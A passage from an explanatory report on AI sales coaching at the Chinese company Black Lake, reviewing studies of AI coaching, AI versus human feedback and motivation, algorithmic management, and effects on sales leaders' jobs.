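The trial also found almost no relationship between participants' opinions of their performance and their scores. After their conversations, 87% thought they had clearly shown understanding, but by the model's scoring only 9% had. If salespeople are no better at judging themselves, even their honest CRM notes will be a poor basis for coaching.

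*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) studied 267 people preparing to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used Trucey, an AI coach that the researchers had built around negotiation theory, some used ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest read a handbook containing the same theory.

Feelings of empowerment rose by 0.26 points with the handbook and by only 0.04 with either AI. The handbook also scored highest for usability, with 80 out of 100 against 79 for ChatGPT and 74 for Trucey, though only its lead over Trucey was statistically significant. Trucey reduced fear of the negotiation the most, but only slightly more than the handbook did. In interviews with 15 other people, many liked rehearsing with the AI but found its advice wordy and scattered. They could read the handbook at their own pace and go back to it.

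The study measured how ready participants felt, which is weak evidence of how ready they were, and none of them negotiated with a real boss as part of it. The result is still useful to a company like Black Lake because a handbook costs almost nothing. Comparing only an AI with a sales leader misses the possibility that a well-written ten-page handbook would help new recruits more than either.

*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025), a European study, comes closest to showing how better information affects a human coach. It followed about 150 agents in a financial company's call centre. Their trainers used to pick three calls per agent and discuss them one-to-one, and both trainers and agents complained that the calls were unrepresentative. In 2023 the trainers of two teams began to receive an AI analysis of every call, which the agents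 never saw.

The agents' calls became about 10% shorter. Fairly new agents improved by 17%, mainly because they put customers on hold less, while longer-serving agents improved by 7% and used fewer filler words. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, if at all. The same people coached the agents as before, so the gain came from the information the AI gave them. This is good evidence that Black Lake's leader could also have given better advice with an analysis of the recordings. But shorter service calls don't show that coaching would raise sales, and the company's most experienced agents did not take part in the standard training, so the study cannot show how they would have responded.

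### Recent trials with salespeople

It is hard to find a published field experiment that measures how coaching by a language model affects sales. Most trials that measure sales test other uses of AI. Liu (2024) analysed a randomised experiment at a leading Chinese insurance agency, where an AI estimated each consumer's interest from their activity on social media advertisements. Agents who saw the estimates sold 14% more. They could already see that activity before the experiment, so the AI helped by interpreting records they had used poorly. A coach that reads long transcripts might help for the same reason, although the insurance software helped agents choose whom to pursue, not how to sell.

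Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, ran a field experiment at a multinational pharmaceutical company. They matched the way employees worked with an AI to whether each employee preferred improving existing methods or inventing new ones. This matching increased sales meetings by 40 percent, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. Without it, the AI could reduce performance by disrupting people's work, according to the University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction*. The matching also covered training, incentives and authority to make decisions, so the increase cannot be attributed to better AI advice alone. More sales meetings also do not necessarily lead to more signed contracts. Still, the result suggests that giving the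 same coach to 420 different people could be a mistake.

The most relevant trial has no reported results yet. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a Stanford study of thousands of sales and support employees at a large technology company. The company randomly gave some of them AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say, and gave the others none. Employees who dealt with the same customer were all in the same group, so that no customer would get AI-assisted service one day and ordinary service the next.

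The researchers plan to measure how often employees pitch a product and how often they win the sale, and to compare the effects by skill and length of service. They also want to know whether employees improve or the less productive ones leave, since either would raise a team's average. Departures matter at Black Lake, where half of the recruits do not finish the boot camp.

The registry lists the study as ongoing until the end of December 2026 and gives no results. The company ran the experiment in 2024 and 2025 and analysed the pitch and win rates itself before the researchers registered the trial in May 2026, so registration offers less protection than usual against choosing the measures that look best. The researchers will also see only totals that the company's staff produce. Because the tools came as a set, the trial may not be able to separate the effect of live suggestions from that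 of the other tools.

### Why vendors' surveys cannot fill the gap

Companies that sell coaching software publish much bigger numbers. Highspot's *How AI-Enabled Coaching Transforms Sales Teams* presents a survey in which 91% of organisations with AI coaching had salespeople who met or beat their goals, compared with 69% of those with traditional methods. The difference may be real, but the survey cannot show that AI coaching caused it, because the organisations decided whether to buy the software.

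Suppose that AI coaching has no effect at all. Suppose also that 95% of well-managed companies meet their sales goals and 55% of other companies do. If 90% of the companies with AI coaching are well managed, the share of them that meet their goals will be

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%.

If only 35% of the companies without it are well managed, their share will be

0.35 × 95% + 0.65 × 55% = 69%.

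These invented companies produce exactly the survey's results, even though their software does nothing. Good management is only one possible explanation for those results. Companies already beating their goals have more money to spend on software, and companies that tried an AI coach, got nothing from it and cancelled would probably count as users of traditional methods.

In the same survey, 79% of respondents said AI coaching led to better conversations with customers. This is weaker evidence than the vote of Black Lake's salespeople, because the respondents were giving opinions of a product their organisations had paid for, while the salespeople at least had a rival's advice to compare.

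## What is left for the human sales leader

Advising salespeople is only part of a sales leader's job. The table divides the job into six parts, using an invented salesperson, Liu, as the example, and shows which parts Black Lake's contest covered.

| Part of the job | Example | In the contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing conversations | Noticing that Liu ignored Chen's complaint | Indirectly, since the AI needed the conversations to give advice |
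| Advising | Telling Liu to go back on Thursday | Yes, the salespeople voted on this |
| Motivating | Getting Liu to make a fifth visit after four refusals | No |
| Setting targets | Deciding how many contracts Liu should sign this quarter | No |
| Judging people | Deciding whether to promote Liu or let him go | No |
| Answering for results | Explaining a bad quarter to Zhou | No |

The contest covered the two parts of the leader's job that are mostly reading and writing, which suit a language model. In practice, the parts of the job affect one another. Liu may follow a leader's advice partly because the same leader will decide on his promotion. A coach without that power is easier to ignore, but Liu may also be more honest with it about what went wrong.

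### Zhou as the AI's co-pilot

On the Macau panel, Zhou called agents "emotionless" and said a sales team still needs motivation, which only a person can provide. But he also said that while many people use AI as a co-pilot for leaders, he was exploring "me co-piloting the AI". According to *China startup Black Lake's AI sales coach beat its most experienced leader*, he said that agents, language models and his executives now make a lot of his decisions.

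Usually, the software suggests and the person decides. A leader might ask an AI what discount to offer Chen, then accept or reject the answer. In Zhou's version, the agent would set the discount. The leader would stop the offer if it looked wrong, or supply a fact the agent lacked, such as that Chen's son is about to take over the workshop.

It is hard to tell how far Zhou has gone with this. His list includes his executives, and every chief executive leaves decisions to executives. Fortune gives no example of a decision that an agent made.

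An agent can't lose a bonus or a job over a bad decision, as an executive can, so the blame has to fall on whoever let it decide or failed to stop it. For the company as a whole, that person is Zhou, who has to answer to his investors whether he took the advice of a person or a program.

Responsibility is less clear further down. Suppose an agent recommends firing a salesperson based on a month of transcripts, and a busy leader approves without reading them. The leader is then responsible for a decision that the software in effect made. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and can refuse one made by automated means alone. A leader's signature might satisfy the wording of that rule even if nobody had thought about the case.

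### Criticism from software and from managers

Agents may be able to motivate people even if they have no emotions. Exercise apps get some people out of bed with little more than a count of consecutive days. Experiments on whether agents can motivate people have produced mixed results.

*A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in China on how people respond to negative feedback. In the first, 128 people imagined selling by phone for a company that analysed their calls. All read that their performance was below the department's average. For 65 people the message came from an AI system called Xiao Ai, and for the other 63 it came from a sales manager, also called Xiao Ai. They then rated how much they wanted to improve, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.49 with the AI and 4.94 with the manager.

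In the other three experiments, employees did short written tasks. Some tasks were objective, such as forecasting sales, and some were subjective, such as settling a conflict between colleagues. Whatever they wrote, participants learned that they were in roughly the bottom fifth. These were their average ratings of how much they wanted to improve:

| Experiment | Participants | Objective task: AI | Objective task: human | Subjective task: AI | Subjective task: human |
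|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 160 | 5.71 | 4.60 | 5.63 | 6.13 |
| Third | 150 | 5.60 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Fourth | 160 | 6.19 | 5.09 | 5.95 | 6.43 |

On objective tasks, criticism from the AI motivated people more than criticism from a human, by over a point in each experiment. On subjective tasks, human criticism motivated them more, by about half a point in two experiments and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been chance. The researchers traced part of the difference to blame: participants were more likely to blame themselves for a bad result when an AI delivered it on objective tasks, or when a human delivered it on subjective ones.

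Selling involves both kinds of work. The number of visits Liu makes is objective, while his handling of Chen's complaint is closer to settling a conflict. By this pattern, software should tell Liu that he makes fewer visits than his colleagues, and a person should tell him that he talked over a customer, but Black Lake gave the second job to the AI. Still, a comment that quotes Chen's own words may feel more objective than a low ranking on a test of tact.

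A serious weakness of the experiments is that they measured only what people said they wanted to do, just after reading the criticism. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also posed as the AI and wrote its feedback themselves. The human evaluators were strangers, and Liu might react quite differently to criticism from a boss he has known for three years.

AI did worse when Marót and colleagues asked Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a review. Expected motivation, where 4 again means no change, averaged 4.79 for a review written by a human, 4.68 for one written by a human and polished by AI, and 3.66 for one written by AI alone. On average, then, participants expected the AI's review to leave them less motivated than before. The main criticism in the review was about communication with colleagues, a subjective matter, so the result fits the Chinese pattern.

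In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) measured effort instead of intentions. They recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food bank and told them that either an AI or a group of people would rate the result. Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those expecting an AI spent 36 to 40 seconds less on the message, a drop of 12–14%. Among those who cared more, the evaluator made no detectable difference. Paying for good ratings made everyone work longer but did not close the gap between those expecting an AI and those expecting people. Neither did telling volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic and emotional writing, as a person might.

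A week later, the volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and the researchers invited them to write a campaign slogan. Unpaid volunteers who received criticism from an AI spent 20% less time on the slogan than those who received the same criticism from people. This conflicts with the Chinese finding that AI criticism is more motivating overall, though writing a moving appeal is also a subjective task. Time spent writing is only a rough measure of effort, and the follow-up result is less certain than the main one.

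*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about quality. People wrote captions for either a human or an AI assessor. Those writing for a human wrote shorter captions, and both ChatGPT and human raters scored them higher once the researchers adjusted for length. Both groups had the same number of bonuses available and the same chance of getting one, so part of the motivation probably came from knowing that a person would read the work.

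The food bank results matter most for Zhou. Committed people worked just as hard for an AI, but they need little motivation from a leader anyway. Effort fell among the people who most needed motivating. However, Black Lake's salespeople have more at stake than volunteers on a survey website, and a contract is a stronger incentive than a one-dollar bonus.

### Encouragement

Praise seems to work better when it comes from a person. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Margalit and Raviv, in which positive feedback from AI managers motivated people less than positive feedback from human managers.

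Sales leaders who have AI write their praise for them risk seeming insincere. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a study in which employees judged messages from supervisors, including congratulations. According to PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, only about 40% thought a supervisor who had relied heavily on AI was sincere, compared with over 80% for one who had used it lightly. Some called using AI for such messages lazy or dishonest.

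Software can encourage people if it isn't presented as their boss. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) compared human and AI exercise partners in a six-month randomised trial, far longer than any of the office experiments. The human partners motivated people through comparison and a sense of mutual responsibility, while the AI partners did so through steady encouragement without judgement. People found the AI partners more dependable. A salesperson who has just been turned away four times might welcome patient encouragement at any hour, but he might make a fifth visit only because his leader will ask about it.

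### Targets, pay and trust

Targets are partly meant to motivate, and how well they do so seems to depend on who sets them. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) paired 244 workers with 244 managers online. The workers dragged sliders to the middle of a line for 90 seconds at a time and earned money for each one they placed correctly. In some rounds, they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number, which was 4, 13 or 26 depending on the group. The minimum improved performance when the manager had chosen to impose it, but not when an algorithm had.

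Workers under the human managers' control were less likely to trust them with any money in a game afterwards. The algorithm imposed the minimum at random, though the workers did not know that. A sales target based on the factories in a district would at least have a reason behind it.

An older experiment with Chinese warehouse workers had the opposite result. UCLA Anderson Review reports that workers who believed an algorithm set their workload were about 16% more productive than those who believed a manager did, and they thought the arrangement fairer. The experiment included only 50 workers, but they were doing their real jobs. People may object less to an algorithm if they suspect the manager has favourites.

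Judging people is riskier to hand over to AI. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in the video game Minecraft, in which 382 players tried to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed fixed rules paid 18 cents, almost 40% less, yet its players were just as motivated and did not feel less fairly treated. A harsher AI paid 11 cents, and motivation fell.

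Zhou could take some comfort from the first AI, since its judgements did not discourage anyone. But Dong and colleagues warn that people may accept unfair pay from software because they do not read disrespect into it, and so never make the complaints that would restrain a stingy boss. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes and the players could not talk to one another, whereas Black Lake's salespeople can compare their pay.

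A team also depends on work that nobody measures. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) reports that workers under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues, even after its researchers accounted for differences between their jobs and organisations. That could hurt a sales force that relies on shared local knowledge, such as which workshop has a back entrance.

Zhou's claim that only a person can motivate a sales team is too strong. Software can encourage people too, and its criticism may sting less than a person's. There is fair support for the more modest claim that a good leader motivates people better than software does in work that calls for tact and judgement.

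### Saving leaders' time or replacing them

Supporters of AI coaching often argue that it takes nothing from managers because they were hardly coaching already. The Sales Management Association's *The AI Sales Coach* (2026), an announcement of an online seminar in May, attributes this to a lack of time rather than skill. Managers have to run the business as well as develop their people, and hiring, forecasts and urgent customer problems come first. If AI takes over practice and feedback on selling skills, managers can concentrate on accountability, motivation and relationships.

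Giving each of Black Lake's 420 or more salespeople an hour of individual coaching a week would take more than ten leaders working on it full-time. Few companies would pay for that, so much of the coaching the AI gives would probably not happen otherwise.

Lack of time is only one obstacle to giving feedback. The University of Portsmouth's *A quarter of managers withhold feedback* (2026) describes an online experiment with 2,620 people in the roles of managers and workers. One in four managers chose not to share feedback, even when it was good. A leader who avoids awkward conversations may still avoid them when given more time, so software has an advantage here because it will send the comment anyway.

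The argument also assumes that companies will let managers keep the time they save. In an invented case, Black Lake has one leader for every ten salespeople, or 42 leaders in all. If AI reviews the visits and each leader can look after 20 salespeople, the company needs only 21 leaders. A growing company might not dismiss anyone, but it could double its sales force without promoting any new leaders.

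Bain's *The New Sales Productivity Equation* (2026), which draws on a January survey of 1,125 executives in 18 industries, finds that companies are spending more on AI and automation and relatively less on new salespeople. Sales hiring in technology grew by 18% between 2017 and 2022, and has since grown by less than 1% a year. If the 18% covers all five years, the earlier rate was only about 3.4% a year, so the slowdown is smaller than it sounds. It could also reflect the end of a technology boom.

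Some companies have gone further and cut jobs. In 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the CRM company Salesforce, said AI agents had helped the company reduce its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce moved some of those people into other work, including sales. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, and its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote that the company needed fewer layers of management to move quickly as AI sped up innovation. Two days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AI was not really the reason, at least for the moment. Companies do cut support staff and management layers while adopting AI, but these cases are weak evidence that an AI coach causes sales leaders to lose their jobs.

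Bain advises giving managers more time to lead. Among the companies with the fastest growth and healthy margins, 60% said their frontline managers mainly lead teams, against 42% of the laggards. But successful companies may simply be able to afford managers who don't sell, and Bain earns money by advising companies on such changes. The survey also found that 49% of companies aim their sales training mainly at new hires and only 29% at experienced staff, so Black Lake's senior salespeople may have had too little coaching before the AI arrived.

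### The Macau panel and the "Google moment"

James Arnett, Wipro's managing director for Southeast Asia, Greater China and South Korea, described the change in leadership as a shift "from directing to orchestrating". For a sales leader, this could mean deciding which visits the AI should review and which salespeople need a human coach, instead of telling each salesperson what to do. The leader must still know enough about selling to notice when the AI's advice is bad, and may lose that knowledge after a few years without reviewing visits.

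Becca Carroll, IDEO's chief strategy officer, said companies need to "move at the speed of trust" when they adopt technology. *AI managers may be efficient do workers trust them* (2025), an article from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes experiments that support her concern. People imagined working under either an AI or a human manager, and they trusted the AI much less even when both made the same decisions.

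Carroll also said a new idea gives little lasting protection, because competitors can release their own version the next day or two weeks later. That applies to the sales coach, since any rival can buy recorders and a language model. A sales team that wears the pins willingly and trusts the company not to use the recordings against it would be much harder to copy, and building that trust is a job for its leaders. All three panelists agreed that people limit what companies can do with AI more than the technology does. IDEO and Wipro have a commercial interest in that view, because both sell help with this kind of change.

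Despite his experiments with AI, Zhou said in his interview with Gordon that the "Google moment" had not come, because AI was only replacing tasks and had not restructured an industry. The sales coach, for example, took over a task, but the department around it apparently kept its structure, with salespeople still visiting factories and a leader still in charge of them.

His own attempt at something bigger is a platform, still in testing, that turns a celebrity's idea into merchandise. It can cut the minimum order for custom collectibles from 10,000 pieces to 100. Factories set minimum orders because they have to spread the cost of design and set-up over the whole batch. If that cost were 50,000 yuan, it would add 5 yuan to each of 10,000 pieces but 500 yuan to each of 100. To keep it at 5 yuan per piece for the smaller batch, the platform would have to cut the total to 500 yuan. That would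 change what kinds of orders a small factory could accept.

Zhou said the real Google moment should restructure an industry "rather than replace human beings", but it is hard to do the first without the second. Google's success drew advertising away from newspapers, and many of their staff lost their jobs even though no software had taken over their work. If factories one day buy software through agents that compare suppliers, Black Lake may need far fewer factory visits, however well its leaders motivate the salespeople who make the visits.
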